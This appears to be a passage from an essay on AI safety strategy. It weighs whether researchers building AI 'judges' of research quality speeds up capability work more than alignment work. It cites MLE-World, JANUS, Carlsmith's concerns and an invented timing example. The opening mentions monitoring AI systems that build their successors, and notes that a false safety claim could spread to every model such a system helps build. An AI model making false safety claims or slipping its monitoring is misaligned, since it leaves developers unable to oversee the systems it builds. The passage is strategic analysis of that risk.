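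Such checks would also become more valuable if AI development sped up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that if AI systems become able to build their own successors, how developers secure them, monitor them and shape their behaviour will matter much more. A false safety claim about one model could then affect every model it helps to build.

### Judges that developers would build anyway

A researcher deciding whether to work on judges should also consider what would happen without their work. If companies will soon have good judges of capability research anyway, the researcher's contribution will do little to speed up that research, and most of its effect may be on alignment research.

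There is good evidence that others are building these judges. Amazon has worked on LM2LM and research world models. *MLE-World* (2026) introduced a model trained to predict a machine learning program's output from its code. It did better than two general coding models but had trouble predicting which programs would run out of time. *JANUS* (2026) uses world models to guide long automated research projects, and its tests include training a small language model and speeding up GPU code. These systems all predict or improve measured results, and a company can save a lot of compute by using them.

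Even if a general judge would be built anyway, someone's work could make it arrive sooner. In the first invented example, getting the judge a month earlier brings the dangerous system forward by about 0.54 months and the safety methods by about 0.27. Alignment researchers therefore lose about eight days for every month by which the judge arrives earlier. If companies already had an equally good judge of capability work, releasing one for alignment work a month earlier would instead gain alignment researchers about eight days.

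The argument also weakens as more people use it. One researcher may be right that a single paper on capability judges makes little difference, but a hundred papers written on that reasoning could together make a large one. A published method also helps all of a company's competitors, whereas a private judge speeds up only that company. And if Jaffe and Sherburn are right that leading developers may not yet train directly for taste, a convincing public demonstration could persuade them to start.

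Avoiding work on judges would also have a downside. Carlsmith fears a situation in which AI systems greatly accelerate capability research while alignment research still depends on slow and scarce human labour. He thinks this would probably end in disaster unless making AI safe requires very little work or developers hold back considerably. If alignment researchers refused to build judges, companies would still have reasons to build them for capability research, so refusing could produce the situation he fears.

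A more selective approach is to build the parts of a judge that mainly help alignment and that companies have less commercial reason to pay for. These could include collections of safety studies with known flaws, experts' comparisons of safety proposals, and the results of failed alignment experiments. Even small collections may be useful. In Wang and colleagues' test on code training, the judge's ranking improved noticeably with only 34 past experiments.
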